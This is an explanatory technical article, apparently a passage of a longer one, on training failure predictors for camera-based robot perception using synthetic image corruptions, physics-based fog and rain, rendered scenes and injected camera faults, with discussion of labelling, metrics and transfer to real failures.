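# Training robot vision failure predictors from synthetic corruptions and simulation

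## What a vision failure predictor is, and why real failures are scarce

A vision failure predictor is a machine-learning model that runs alongside a robot's camera-based perception and estimates whether the perception output is wrong or about to go wrong. Delivery robots, drones, driver-assistance systems and many robot arms depend on cameras. A perception model, now usually a deep neural network, turns the camera's images into a list of detected objects, a segmentation (a label such as "road" or "pedestrian" for every pixel), a depth map, or the robot's own position. A planner uses that output to choose a path, and a controller turns the path into motion. If the robot has no other sensors, neither the planner nor the controller can check the perception output against the scene.

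A delivery robot on a pavement processes ten images a second. Low sun hits the lens, and the depth map shows clear ground where a bollard stands, so the planner routes the robot through the bollard. A failure predictor takes the same image, the perception model's internal activations or the model's output, and returns a failure score between 0 and 1. If the score passes a threshold, the robot switches to a fallback, such as slowing down, stopping, handing control to a simpler program or calling a person. Robotics researchers often call this introspective perception, after *Introspective Perception* (2016) by Daftry, Zeng and colleagues.

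Fallbacks have their own risks. In their literature survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) point out that handing control to a human driver can be hazardous when the situation calls for a fast reaction, and that emergency braking may be unsafe on a motorway. A predictor therefore does harm if it raises the alarm too often or too late.

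The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating an alleged defect in Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras alone. The system is supposed to detect when glare, fog or dust has degraded the cameras' view and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system either did not detect the condition or gave no alert until immediately before impact. According to Tesla's analysis, a later update to the detector might have affected three of the nine. NHTSA has since deepened the investigation, and its July 2026 letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, adds that the drivers may not have known that conditions had exceeded what the system could handle.

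### Perception failures and task failures

A perception failure is an output of the perception model that is wrong by more than a stated tolerance. Where the output is a class label, the tolerance is trivial, since a label is either right or wrong. Where it is a number, somebody has to choose. A network that predicts a steering angle will always be off by some amount, as Ferreira and colleagues observe, and only a threshold turns the error into a failure. Write f for the perception model, x for the image, Ω(x) for the true answer, d for the distance between two answers and τ for the tolerance. The model fails on x when

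d(f(x), Ω(x)) > τ.

One principled way to set the tolerance τ is to use the largest perception error the controller is designed to withstand. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) does this for model predictive control (MPC), in which the controller repeatedly plans a short stretch ahead. The controller is designed to withstand perception errors up to a fixed bound, and a monitor predicts when the actual error exceeds it.

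A task failure occurs when a robot does not complete its task, whether or not perception was the cause. Task failures and perception failures can each occur without the other. A robot with a perfect depth map can still slip on wet leaves and end up in a hedge. A perception model may also label a tree as a street lamp, an example from the same survey, without changing how the vehicle drives. The same type of error can be harmless or deadly. In emergency braking, a car should stop for a pedestrian but only slow down for a moving vehicle ahead, so mistaking a van for a car changes nothing, while mistaking a pedestrian for a car may kill someone. The survey also describes work by Dreossi and colleagues in which an obstacle detector's errors were dangerous only at certain combinations of speed and distance.

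Some researchers therefore want the alarm to depend on an error's consequences. *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) compares the risk to the vehicle's motion plan in the perceived scene with the risk in other plausible versions of that scene, and raises an alarm only when a perception failure puts the plan at significant risk. This reduces needless stops, but the method can catch a missed pedestrian only if the plausible scenes it generates include one.

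A predictor learns to predict whichever kind of failure its labels mark, either task failures or perception failures. Task failures are easy to label, since a person can see that the robot hit a bollard. But they are rarer than perception failures, and some have causes that no image shows, such as a slipping wheel. Labelling perception failures requires knowing the right answer for each image.

### Unusual, unsure and wrong

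Much of the literature conflates whether an image is unusual compared with the perception model's training data, whether the model is unsure (it spreads its confidence over several answers), and whether the model's output is wrong. The invented cases below show the differences.

| Case | Image unusual? | Model unsure? | Output wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A parked car under coloured festival lights; the model gives "car" 97% confidence | yes | no | no |
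| An ordinary street at dusk with a vehicle half in shadow; the model gives "van" 48% and "car" 45%, and it is a van | no | yes | no |
| An ordinary street at noon with a cyclist partly behind a post; the model reports empty road with 98% confidence | no | no | yes |

Only the last case is a perception failure, and both an unusual-image detector and an uncertainty score would miss it. Both would also stop the robot unnecessarily in one of the other two cases.

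The same disagreements occur with real images. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) gradually brightened images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten classes. Their network's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the original images to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% at brightness factors of two, three and four. No particular brightness marks where images become "unusual". Even at factor four, the network correctly classified one washed-out cat, yet it mislabeled an unaltered photograph of a frog.

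Their main experiment measured how many of a network's errors a perfect detector of unusual images would catch. They knew which images came from the normal test set and which from the unusual one, so they could simulate the detector's answers. They did this for 27 pairings of normal and unusual data and two network designs. The perfect detector did best where the unusual images showed objects of classes that the network had never learned, since every output on those images is wrong by definition. Even there, in the median case, it missed more than 7% of the errors, all of them on normal images. It missed a larger share where the unusual images were brightened, blurred, pixelated or deliberately manipulated, and there it also rejected many correct outputs. The experiment used small classification images, which are very different from a robot's video, but a detector of unusual images cannot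 flag an error on a normal image of any size.

Uncertainty estimates also fail as a substitute for a failure predictor, but for different reasons. Ferreira and colleagues note that a classifier's default confidence scores are often too high, so a network can be wrong with great confidence. Engineers can get better estimates by running the same image through the network several times while randomly switching off some of its units (Monte Carlo dropout), or by training several copies and measuring how much they disagree (an ensemble). Computing time and memory then grow with the number of runs or copies, and a robot with a small onboard computer can seldom spare them. *Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots* (Rabiee and Biswas, 2023) distinguishes errors caused by the model's limits, as when a network trained only on outdoor scenes has to segment a room, from errors caused by noise or missing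 information in the data, as when part of the scene lies in deep shadow. Detecting unusual images helps with the first kind of error but does little about the second, which improving the model doesn't remove either.

A failure predictor is a separate model that estimates, from the image or from the perception model's internals or outputs, whether a failure is present or coming. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors* describes unusual-image and uncertainty scores as heuristics that correlate with perception faults. A predictor trained on labelled successes and failures learns to predict the fault itself, though it offers no guarantee either. An earlier survey, *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (2021), groups such predictors separately from monitors that look for inconsistencies while the robot runs and monitors that rely on uncertainty or unusual inputs. Many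 of these other monitors can be built using only normal data, but a predictor that learns from failures needs examples of them, and a competent robot produces few.

### How long it takes to collect failures

Suppose, for illustration, that a perception model fails on one frame in 10,000 and the camera captures 10 frames a second. The model then fails about once every 1,000 seconds, or 17 minutes. Collecting a modest training set of 5,000 failures would take about 1,390 hours of driving, or 174 eight-hour days.

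Many of the 5,000 failing frames are also nearly copies of one another, because the sun stays in the lens or the cyclist stays behind the post from one frame to the next. If each episode lasts two seconds, it fills 20 neighbouring frames, so the 5,000 failures come from only 250 separate episodes. Collecting 5,000 different episodes at the same failure rate would take about 27,800 hours, more than three years of driving day and night.

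Somebody also has to find the failures among the 50 million frames in those 1,390 hours, and wrong outputs aren't labelled as wrong. Finding them requires a reference to compare against, which can be a person who annotates the frame, a laser scanner, a second camera, or a slower and better model. At ten seconds per frame, a person would take a hundred times as long to check the drive as the robot took to drive it. Rabiee and Biswas criticise earlier failure predictors because they needed enough labelled failures before the robot went into service. Their own method has the robot label its data by checking its sensors and its successive estimates against each other, which removes most of the human labour. However, the robot still has to fail in operation first, and the consistency checks have to be right where the perception model is wrong.

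Nobody can responsibly collect the worst failures by letting them happen. For example, a car can't be allowed to overlook pedestrians in fog until there is enough training data. Ordinary data collection is therefore least likely to supply the failures that matter most to a predictor.

Failures become scarcer as perception models improve. A model that fails half as often must be driven twice as far to produce the same number of failures. Failures already collected also become less useful when the model changes, because they are specific to the model that made them. In Guérin and colleagues' formal account, the ideal monitor flags exactly the images on which a model f is wrong, so a network f′ with a different design or different weights generally has a different ideal monitor. Engineers who kept the old images and their reference answers can recover some of their value by running the new model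 on them and relabeling them. But engineers usually, and sensibly, retrain the perception model on its known failures, which leaves fewer for the predictor to learn from.

Researchers respond to this scarcity by manufacturing failures. They corrupt clean images, simulate a scene or a camera fault, or generate video. Manufactured failures cost little and hurt nobody, and because researchers control the scene or have the clean original, they often know the right answer. They can also run a new perception model on the same images overnight. But predictors need to catch field failures, which happen in real use without anyone provoking them, and manufactured failures may differ from these in ways that a predictor picks up.

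### What would show that it works

Three scores recur in the tests. Recall is the share of failures that the predictor flags. The false alarm rate is the share of failure-free cases that it flags. Average precision, a score from 0 to 1, summarises how often flags are right as the threshold for flagging is lowered. It depends on how common failures are in the test data.

That dependence can be very misleading. Suppose a predictor has a recall of 90% and a false alarm rate of 1%. If half the images in a test set are failures, about 99% of its flags are correct. On the robot above, with one failure in 10,000 frames, the same predictor raises about 100 false flags for each failure, or six a minute, and fewer than 1% of its flags are correct. Manufactured test sets tend to contain many failures because they are built to supply them.

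Knowing whether predictors trained on manufactured failures catch field failures thus depends partly on how they are tested. According to Ferreira and colleagues, most studies of shifted conditions inject perturbations into test images, so the test failures are artificial too. They also report that several monitoring methods performed unsatisfactorily in their earlier benchmark, despite good results in the papers that introduced them.

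The evidence on the question varies in how closely it reflects a robot in service. Theory gives conditions under which a predictor should carry over from one kind of data to another. Tests in a simulator can establish that the failures are predictable at all. Tests on real images, using a predictor trained only on manufactured failures, come closer to service, as do trials of failure detectors on physical robot arms. Researchers can also run the same perception model under artificial and natural fog, rain or darkness and check whether it fails similarly in both. Service records come closest but are the hardest to interpret. In an investigation covering an estimated 2.4 million vehicles, for example, Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its internal data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, and the agency believes that crashes may have gone unreported as a result.

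## How failing images are made: corruptions, simulated weather and sensor faults

Most manufactured failures start from a clean image with a known correct answer. A researcher degrades the image, runs the perception model on the degraded copy and compares the output with the known answer. The copy becomes a training example of a failure if the difference exceeds the tolerance τ, and of a success otherwise. Degrading an image does not guarantee a failure, so most methods have a severity setting that ranges from barely visible damage to an unusable picture.

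Some corruptions make an image's original labels wrong. Noise leaves a pedestrian in the same place, so her label is still correct, but stretching the image moves her, and the researcher has to move the label too. Otherwise a correct output counts as a failure, and the failure predictor learns from a false example.

### The 15 common corruptions

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, assembled a set of image corruptions that many later researchers have extended. They applied 15 algorithms at five severities each to photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, which gives 75 damaged versions of every photograph.

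| Group | Corruptions | What they imitate |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | low light, the random arrival of light, bit errors |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | poor focus, a frosted window, a fast-moving camera, a fast approach |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness | precipitation, ice on the lens, haze, changing daylight |
| Digital | contrast, elastic, pixelation, JPEG | lighting, local stretching, enlarged low-resolution images, compression |

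All 15 need only the image itself. Write x for a pixel's clean brightness, from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and y for its corrupted brightness. Gaussian noise adds a random number to every pixel:

y = x + σn

Here n comes from a standard normal distribution and σ sets the severity. The algorithm then cuts off values below 0 or above 1. Shot noise imitates the random arrival of photons:

y = Poisson(λx) / λ

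λ is the average number of photons that a white pixel collects, and Poisson(λx) is a random count with average λx. Such a count typically strays from its average by the square root of that average. With λ = 100, a white pixel collects about 100 photons, give or take 10, which is an error of 10%. A dark pixel with x = 0.04 collects 4, give or take 2, an error of 50%. Lowering λ makes the noise more severe, and the shadows suffer first. Impulse noise sets a random share of the pixel values to the minimum or maximum.

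Real noise arises on the sensor chip, before the camera's image processor turns the raw signal into a picture. Each pixel on the chip usually records only one colour, so the processor fills in the other two from neighbouring pixels. It also smooths the image, brightens dark areas and compresses the result. These steps often turn the noise into soft, coloured blotches and remove some fine detail before the picture reaches the perception model. The formulas above instead add noise to the finished picture, independently at each pixel. A failure predictor could learn to look for the resulting speckle, which few real cameras produce.

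Motion blur averages each pixel with its neighbours along a line:

y(i, j) = Σₖ wₖ · x(i + k cos θ, j + k sin θ)

The pair (i, j) is the pixel's position, θ is the direction of the movement, and the weights wₖ add up to 1. A longer line gives a more severe blur. The formula blurs near and far objects equally, which is roughly right when a camera turns, but when it travels, near objects should blur more. Suppose the exposure lasts 20 milliseconds and the camera's focal length corresponds to 1,000 pixels. A robot turning at half a radian per second blurs the image by about 10 pixels. A robot driving at 1.5 metres per second with a sideways-facing camera moves 3 centimetres during the exposure, which blurs a bollard 2 metres away by 15 pixels and a house 20 metres away by 1.5.

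Synthetic motion blur also renders bright lights incorrectly. A pixel cannot record anything brighter than white, so a street lamp 100 times too bright for the camera gets the same value as a white wall. When a real camera moves by 15 pixels during an exposure, the lamp leaves a white streak, because a fifteenth of its light still saturates each pixel. The blur algorithm averages the recorded values instead, which leaves only a faint grey line.

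The five severity levels have no physical unit. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe the range as "negligible to pulverizing", and fog at level 3 doesn't correspond to a specific visibility in metres. The same level can also be harder for one corruption than for another. Fog often hides an object's class more than a change in brightness does, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a network's errors on each corruption by those of AlexNet, an older network, before averaging.

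The 15 corruptions are meant for testing rather than training, because researchers who fit them would overestimate how robust their networks are. The benchmark includes four spare types for tuning: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, changed colour saturation, and spatter, which imitates rain or mud on the lens. Likewise, researchers who train a failure predictor on the 15 corruptions have to test it on something else.

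Image classifiers can fail on pictures with hardly any corruption. Hendrycks and Dietterich also made short sequences in which a photograph changes slightly from frame to frame. When the picture gradually changed in scale, ResNet-18, a widely used image classifier, gave different answers on neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time. At least one answer in each such pair was wrong, though both frames look fine to a person. A failure predictor trained only on visibly corrupted images may miss these failures.

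### Fog

The common set generates its fog with the diamond-square algorithm, which produces cloud-like patterns. The algorithm puts random values at the corners of a square, fills in the points between them with averages plus a random offset, and repeats this on ever smaller squares. The fog differs from image to image but does not depend on distance, so it can cover a kerb in front of the robot as thickly as a church at the end of the street.

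The standard optical model of fog does depend on distance. For each pixel,

I = R·t + L·(1 − t), with t = exp(−βd)

R is the colour of the object in clear air and I is the colour the camera records. L is the airlight, the daylight that the fog scatters towards the camera. The transmission t is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera, d is the distance in metres, and β sets the thickness of the fog.

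Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2017), in *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*, used this model to add fog to Cityscapes, a set of street scenes filmed from a car. They define visibility as the greatest distance at which t is still at least 5%. Since exp(−2.996) is 0.05, visibility equals 2.996/β. With β = 0.02 per metre it comes to about 150 metres. At 50 metres t is exp(−1), so 37% of the direct signal remains. A dark bollard with a brightness of 50 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, seen against an airlight of 220, turns into 50 × 0.37 + 220 × 0.63, or about 157. The contrast between two objects at the same distance shrinks by the factor t:

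| Distance | Transmission t | A difference of 80 grey levels shrinks to |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 82% | 65 |
| 50 m | 37% | 29 |
| 100 m | 14% | 11 |
| 150 m | 5% | 4 |
| 300 m | 0.2% | 0.2 |

In the last row, the difference is smaller than one grey level, so the digital image does not show it. If the clean image has a label for a pedestrian at that distance, missing her counts as a failure of the perception model, although no model could have found her. Whether the predictor should learn from such cases depends on what the robot does after an alarm. The alarm is useful if the robot responds by slowing down in fog, but a car that brakes for every invisible pedestrian 300 metres away would hardly move.

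The fog model needs a depth map, which gives a distance for every pixel. Cityscapes photographs were taken with two cameras side by side, and software estimates distance from the shift between the two images, but the map has large holes and errors. Sakaridis and colleagues first discard depths where the colours in the two images don't match. They then divide the picture into about 2,000 small patches of similar colour and fit a flat surface to each patch that has enough valid depths. They give each remaining patch the surface of a similar patch nearby. A final filter smooths the transmission, the fraction of light from the scene that reaches the camera through the fog, while keeping it sharp at edges in the photograph.

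These repairs matter because a wrong depth produces the wrong fog. With β = 0.02, a lamp post 10 metres away keeps 82% of its signal, and the house 60 metres behind it keeps 25%. If the depth map puts the post at the house's distance, the post fades into the background, although it would be clear in a real photograph. Sakaridis and colleagues fine-tuned a segmentation network on their foggy images and tested it on 101 photographs of real fog. It scored 37.8% in mean intersection over union, which measures how well predicted regions overlap the true ones. It scored 36.2% when they filled the holes by copying the nearest valid depth instead, and 34.9% without any training on fog.

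Their filter also introduced errors. *Model Adaptation with Synthetic and Real Data* (2018) describes colour textures leaking from the photograph into the transmission, which would turn a striped wall into stripes of thicker and thinner fog. Foggy Cityscapes-DBF, the later version in *Curriculum Model Adaptation with Synthetic and Real Data* (2019), takes the outlines of objects from human labels, so it better preserves the edges between neighbouring objects at very different distances. *Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data* (2019) avoids estimated depth by adding fog to computer-rendered streets, where the distance is known exactly. The researchers judged their own images by eye to be far more realistic than the original Foggy Cityscapes.

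A programmer can misapply the fog formula even with perfect depth, because many depth maps record the distance to the plane of the camera, while fog acts along the whole path of the light. At the edge of an image with an 80-degree field of view, that path is 30% longer than the recorded depth, so an object listed at 50 metres should keep 27% of its signal, not the 37% calculated from the recorded depth.

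The model also assumes that fog is equally thick everywhere and that one constant airlight fills the scene. Real fog drifts in banks, and at night it glows around headlamps and street lights, which a constant airlight cannot reproduce. Adding fog to sunny photographs looks unrealistic because their sharp shadows remain. The software that picks the airlight from the brightest parts of the image sometimes picks something other than the sky. Sakaridis and colleagues therefore kept only images with an overcast sky and an airlight pixel labelled as sky, which left 550 of 3,475 finely labelled images. They also made 20,000 foggy images without this check, accepting lower quality for more variety.

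Computed fog also gets noise wrong, but for a different reason than the common set. Real fog weakens the light before it reaches the sensor, which then adds its full noise. The formula multiplies the finished photograph by t, including its noise. Noise of 4 grey levels shrinks to 1.5 at 50 metres, so distant objects in computed fog look less noisy than they should. Some perception failures that real fog would cause may therefore never appear in the training set.

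### Focus, movement and light in three dimensions

*3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* (Kar, Yeo and colleagues, 2022) extended the same idea from fog to 20 corruption types, nearly all of which use the geometry of the scene. To simulate motion blur, the method turns the image and its depth map into a cloud of coloured points, moves a virtual camera through the cloud, and combines the views along the way. Near objects smear more than distant ones, as they would for the robot with the sideways camera. The virtual camera sometimes uncovers areas that the photograph never showed, and a second algorithm generates content to fill them.

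To simulate poor focus, some methods slice the scene into layers by distance and blur each layer according to how far it lies from the part in focus. *Omnidata* (2021) reports that networks trained only on images refocused this way to estimate surface orientation coped better with both refocusing and flat blur than networks trained on flat blur.

The inputs determine what a research group can make from the data it already has.

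| Input | What researchers can make |
|---|---|
| One image | the 15 common corruptions, low-light noise, fewer colour levels, most camera faults |
| Image and depth map | fog that thickens with distance, poor focus, motion blur with parallax, errors from video compression and transmission |
| Full 3D model of the scene | new lights and shadows, a tilted camera, objects hidden behind other objects |

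Few robot datasets come with full 3D models, but a missing depth map is easier to replace. Kar and colleagues used a network to estimate depth from single photographs. Perception errors under corruptions built on estimated depth correlated at 0.79 with errors under corruptions built on true depth, across 1,280 indoor images and three corruption types. Outdoor scenes may be harder because they span a much larger range of distances. The check on realism is also indirect, because it compared their blur with another synthetic blur, made in the commercial visual effects program Adobe After Effects. The errors caused by the two blurs correlated at 0.80.

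For a failure predictor, the most useful finding may be that different corruptions cause different errors. Kar and colleagues measured the correlation between perception errors under different corruptions and found an average of 0.32 within the common set, 0.28 within their own, and 0.30 between the two. So a training set with only one kind of blur probably contains few of the failures that other corruptions would produce. They also matched their severity levels to those of the common set, using a score for how similar a corrupted image is to its original. Level 3 therefore means a similar amount of visible damage in both sets, but it doesn't correspond to a measurement in lux or metres.

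### Rain, snow and night

In images of falling rain, distant drops merge into a veil that lowers contrast, much like thin fog, and nearby drops appear as streaks. *Physics-Based Rendering for Improving Robustness to Rain* (2019) presents a method that simulates both effects and varies the streaks' appearance with the background behind them. The researchers set the rainfall in millimetres per hour, a unit that weather stations also use. In a comparison with real photographs that used 100 and 200 millimetres per hour, which is extremely heavy rain, viewers' realism ratings for this method were closer to those for real rain than their ratings for earlier methods were.

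How rain looks in an image depends strongly on the camera. A drop two millimetres across falls at roughly 6.5 metres per second, so it falls 6.5 centimetres during a 10-millisecond exposure. At a distance of 2 metres, this makes a streak about 32 pixels long with the camera described earlier. With a 1-millisecond exposure, the streak is only 3 pixels long. Simulated streaks made for one camera can therefore be wrong for another, even in identical rain.

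*Rain rendering for evaluating and improving robustness to bad weather* (2020) compares three ways to add rain to existing driving images: a physical simulation, a neural network that translates images between dry and rainy weather, and a combination of the two. Viewers judged the rain as much as 73% more realistic than rain from the best earlier method. On images from three driving datasets, simulated rain reduced object detection performance by about 15% and segmentation performance by about 60%, and it increased depth errors sixfold. These measures are not directly comparable, but the gap is large enough to matter when planning a training set, because rain that causes many depth failures may cause few detection failures.

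Physical simulation of falling drops leaves the ground dry, so the images lack the reflections of headlamps and shop windows, the glare that hides lane markings, and the spray behind lorries that come with a wet road. A learned image translation model can add wet surfaces if they are common in its rainy training photographs, but researchers lose direct control over the amount of rain. They also can no longer be sure that the labels still hold, because the network may erase a distant cyclist or turn a shadow into a puddle. Newer editors use diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, and carry the same risk to the labels. A person or a second model has to check the edited images, which brings back some of the labelling work that synthetic failures were meant to avoid.

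Synthetic snow is usually cruder than synthetic rain. A typical method scatters bright specks over the image, smears them in one direction and lightens the colours. This imitates falling snow but leaves the ground bare. Snow on the ground may well be the greater problem for a delivery robot, because it buries kerbs and changes the shape of everything it covers. An overlay can't add it without a model of the ground.

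The simplest way to simulate night is to darken a daytime photograph. Kar and colleagues also add noise that models both the random arrival of photons and the electronic noise of the sensor, which is more faithful than adding the same Gaussian noise everywhere. But at night the light comes from lamps instead of the sun, and a darkened photograph lacks the pools of light and long shadows they cast. The lighting corruptions of Kar and colleagues do add new lamps, including one at the camera's position that imitates a flash, but they require a full 3D model of the scene.

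Automatic exposure also links effects that corruption algorithms treat separately. In the dark, the camera lengthens the exposure, which adds motion blur, and raises the gain, which amplifies noise. When low sun enters the frame, the camera shortens the exposure and the pavement turns nearly black. A brightness corruption that raises every pixel value reproduces neither case. Researchers can apply several corruptions in a row, but then they have to choose how much blur to add at each level of darkness, which depends on the camera.

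On robots with both cameras and a laser scanner (lidar), simulated weather has to affect the data from both. Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026), in *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?*, tested vehicle perception under simulated fog, snow, rain, sun glare and night. Their fog also removes distant laser points and weakens the rest, and their snow adds false points. Only night leaves the laser data unchanged. If researchers fogged only the camera images, a predictor could learn to associate failure with a hazy image paired with a perfect laser scan, a combination that real fog does not produce.

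### Rendered scenes

Researchers can also render the whole scene and choose the weather, the position of the sun and every object in it. The renderer provides exact labels for the distance and class of each pixel. It can also reproduce effects that overlays miss, such as reflections on a wet road or the shadow of a lamp post at night, if the software models them. CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, also lets researchers drive a simulated car through the scene, so a perception failure can cause a task failure.

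Rendering is particularly good for finding the point where a perception model starts to fail. Kar and colleagues moved a virtual camera around scanned rooms so that other objects gradually hid a target, and measured how well two segmentation networks still found it. Predictions for a fridge hardly changed until half of it was hidden, while the better network's performance on a couch declined steadily as more of it disappeared. Deleting random squares from a photograph would not reveal this, because how real objects hide each other depends on the layout of the room.

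Rendered images have a larger sim-to-real gap than corrupted photographs. Rendered surfaces tend to be too clean and too regular, and the virtual camera has no noise or lens flaws unless somebody programs them. A rendered world also contains only what its designers thought to include, so if nobody modelled a reflective advertising pillar, the training data will contain no perception failures on advertising pillars. Corrupted photographs start from real streets, which can contain objects the experimenters did not anticipate.

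### Dirt, water and faults in the camera

Weather affects the scene, but many failures begin at the camera. A drop on the lens, for example, refracts light and blocks part of the view. Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, model it by drawing tilted streaks on the image. Outside the streaks, the pixels stay as they were. Inside a streak, the new value is

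y = a·x + (1 − a)·N

where a is a random transparency and N is random noise that stands in for the refraction. A real drop works as a tiny lens and shows a small, distorted view of the scene, often upside down. Because the camera focuses far beyond the lens, the drop also looks blurred at its edges. Noise reproduces the loss of information but not the misleading picture inside the drop, which might cause a perception model to see an object that is not there.

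Dirt also stays in place, covering the same pixels for hours while the street moves past. If an algorithm draws a new random splash on every frame, a predictor that looks at several frames in a row learns to recognise a flicker that real mud doesn't have. Keeping one pattern for a whole stretch of video avoids this.

Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, build this distinction into an open-source toolkit for injecting faults into recorded data. ("Exteroceptive" sensors are those that observe the outside world.) A crack in the lens keeps its shape throughout a burst, a run of consecutive faulty frames, while transient faults change from frame to frame. The toolkit has 94 routines for cameras, lidar and radar, and 41 of these are for cameras. They sort faults by root cause:

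| Cause | Camera routines | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 15 | dead pixels, cracked lens, bands across the image |
| Environment | 13 | glare, condensation, dirt on the protective window |
| Calibration | 4 | lens distortion, wrong white balance |
| Software | 6 | lost image data, frozen or delayed frames |
| Combinations | 3 | cracked lens with condensation |

Faults that vary in strength have four severities, from mild to extreme, and faults that develop slowly can worsen in steps. Users can set the position and length of each burst or let the toolkit draw them at random. The toolkit labels every frame with the fault, its category, its severity and the part of the camera it affects. It also saves its random seeds so that other groups can reproduce the same images.

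Software faults can produce images that look normal. The toolkit simulates a camera crash by repeating the last good frame, and its delay fault delivers frames up to 0.8 seconds late, during which a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels 11 metres. A failure predictor that examines one image at a time cannot detect either fault, because each image is sharp and well lit but out of date. It needs several frames or a timestamp. Zhang and colleagues represent the loss of a camera with a black image, which any program that measures average brightness would catch, so a predictor can score well on black frames having learnt very little.

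The toolkit's labels mark sensor faults, which may or may not cause perception failures. A few dead pixels in the sky probably cause none. A predictor trained directly on these labels detects broken cameras, which is useful for maintenance but will stop the robot for harmless defects. To train a failure predictor, researchers still have to run the perception model on every faulty frame and compare its output with the right answer.

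Possenti and colleagues chose their severities mostly by judgement and have not calibrated them against damaged cameras. Their published examples are single images that illustrate a fault, with no measurement of its effect on perception. They apply the faults after the camera's image processing so that the toolkit works on any public dataset, and the objection about noise in finished pictures applies here too. Apart from the built-in combinations, each frame receives at most one fault, whereas an old camera on a delivery robot may have a scratched lens, dead pixels and mud together. They advise anyone who trains on the synthetic faults to validate the result on real degraded data.

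FADE, a method by Tian and colleagues, covers 16 types of camera fault. Seven come from damage to the camera, such as a broken lens, dirt inside the body or a camera knocked out of position by bumps, and nine come from outside, such as raindrops, snow or mist on the lens. FADE injects these faults into Apollo, Baidu's self-driving system, which combines cameras with lidar. It runs the same simulated drive with and without a fault to find dangerous behaviour that the fault caused, and a search algorithm then adjusts the faults to find more such cases. In tests with a physical Apollo vehicle, Tian and colleagues reproduced more than 60% of the safety violations they had found.

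This is better evidence of realism than viewer ratings because it is based on what the vehicle did. However, it covers staged faults on one system, and a safety violation is a task failure, not necessarily a perception failure. The search also favours the most harmful settings. Its results would therefore contain far more catastrophic lens faults than mildly dirty lenses, and a predictor trained on them could give failure scores that are too high in ordinary driving.

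## How the predictor is trained, and when theory says it should transfer

Training a failure predictor takes the same seven steps whether the images are corrupted photographs, simulated camera faults or rendered scenes:

1. Take clean images with known right answers, from recordings that played no part in training the perception model.
2. Degrade each image with a random corruption or fault at a random severity, or render new scenes. Leave some images clean.
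3. Run the perception model f on every image, with the same weights that the robot will use.
4. Measure the error e = d(f(x), Ω(x)), the distance between the model's answer and the true one.
5. Label the image 1 (failure) if e exceeds the tolerance τ, and 0 otherwise.
6. Train a second model g to predict the label, or the error itself.
7. Choose the score above which the robot will act, using held-out images that g did not train on.

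The condition in step 1 matters because a network rarely fails on images it has already learned. In Guérin and colleagues' experiments, an image classifier got 127 of its 50,000 training images wrong (0.25%), against 6.3% of the test images. In step 7, the held-out images should come from recordings not used for training. One photograph can yield dozens of corrupted copies, and if these are split between the training and held-out sets, g can score well by recognising the street.

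In step 6, a classifier usually minimises the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −y·log g(x) − (1 − y)·log(1 − g(x))

Here y is the label and g(x) the failure score. With plenty of data, the loss is lowest when g(x) equals the share of failures among images like x. An error regressor instead minimises (g(x) − e)², where e is the vision model's error, and this is lowest when g(x) equals the average error. Engineers can then change the tolerance without relabelling, but the average can hide rare large errors. If a depth model is right about a glass door nine times in ten and wrong by 5 metres the tenth time, the average error is 0.5 metres. With a tolerance of 1 metre, the regressor never raises the alarm, while a classifier outputs a 10% chance of failure. Training the regressor to predict a high percentile of the error avoids this problem.

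### Labelling by error or by corruption

Researchers can label images with less work by marking every degraded image 1 and every clean image 0, which requires neither correct answers nor a run of the perception model. A predictor trained on these labels learns to detect degraded images rather than perception failures.

Suppose a pedestrian stands 25 metres from the robot. In mild fog with a visibility of 300 metres, 78% of her signal reaches the camera, and a contrast of 80 grey levels falls to 62. In severe fog with a visibility of 30 metres, only 8% does, and the contrast falls to 7. In this example, the perception model detects her in mild fog but misses her in severe fog.

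| Image | Label by corruption | Label by error |
|---|---|---|
| Clear street, pedestrian found | 0 | 0 |
| Mild fog, pedestrian found | 1 | 0 |
| Severe fog, pedestrian missed | 1 | 1 |
| Clear street, cyclist behind a post missed | 0 | 1 |

g can predict the corruption column perfectly by detecting haze, so training on that column doesn't require it to learn whether a person is still visible. A robot that relied on g would stop in every light mist and drive on towards the cyclist. g would also score almost perfectly on held-out data labelled by the same rule, so testing on that data would not expose the problem. To predict the error column, g has to distinguish mild fog from severe fog, and the cyclist's street from the empty one.

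Labelling every corrupted image as a failure can make most of the labels wrong. Guérin and colleagues' classifier still got four in five photographs right at a brightness factor of two, and this rule would have labelled those as failures.

Treating every clean image as a success also does some harm. Guérin and colleagues tested this on Outside-the-Box, a monitor that stores the range of the network's internal activations for each class and flags any image whose activations fall outside it. When they computed the ranges without the images that the network had misclassified, average recall rose from 0.75 to 0.77, and the share of flags that were correct stayed at 0.68. The gain was small, but they removed only a small number of images.

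If the simulator also models the robot's movement, step 5 can label task failures instead. In *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024) labelled an image of a simulated runway as a failure if the aircraft, steering by its camera, would later leave the runway.

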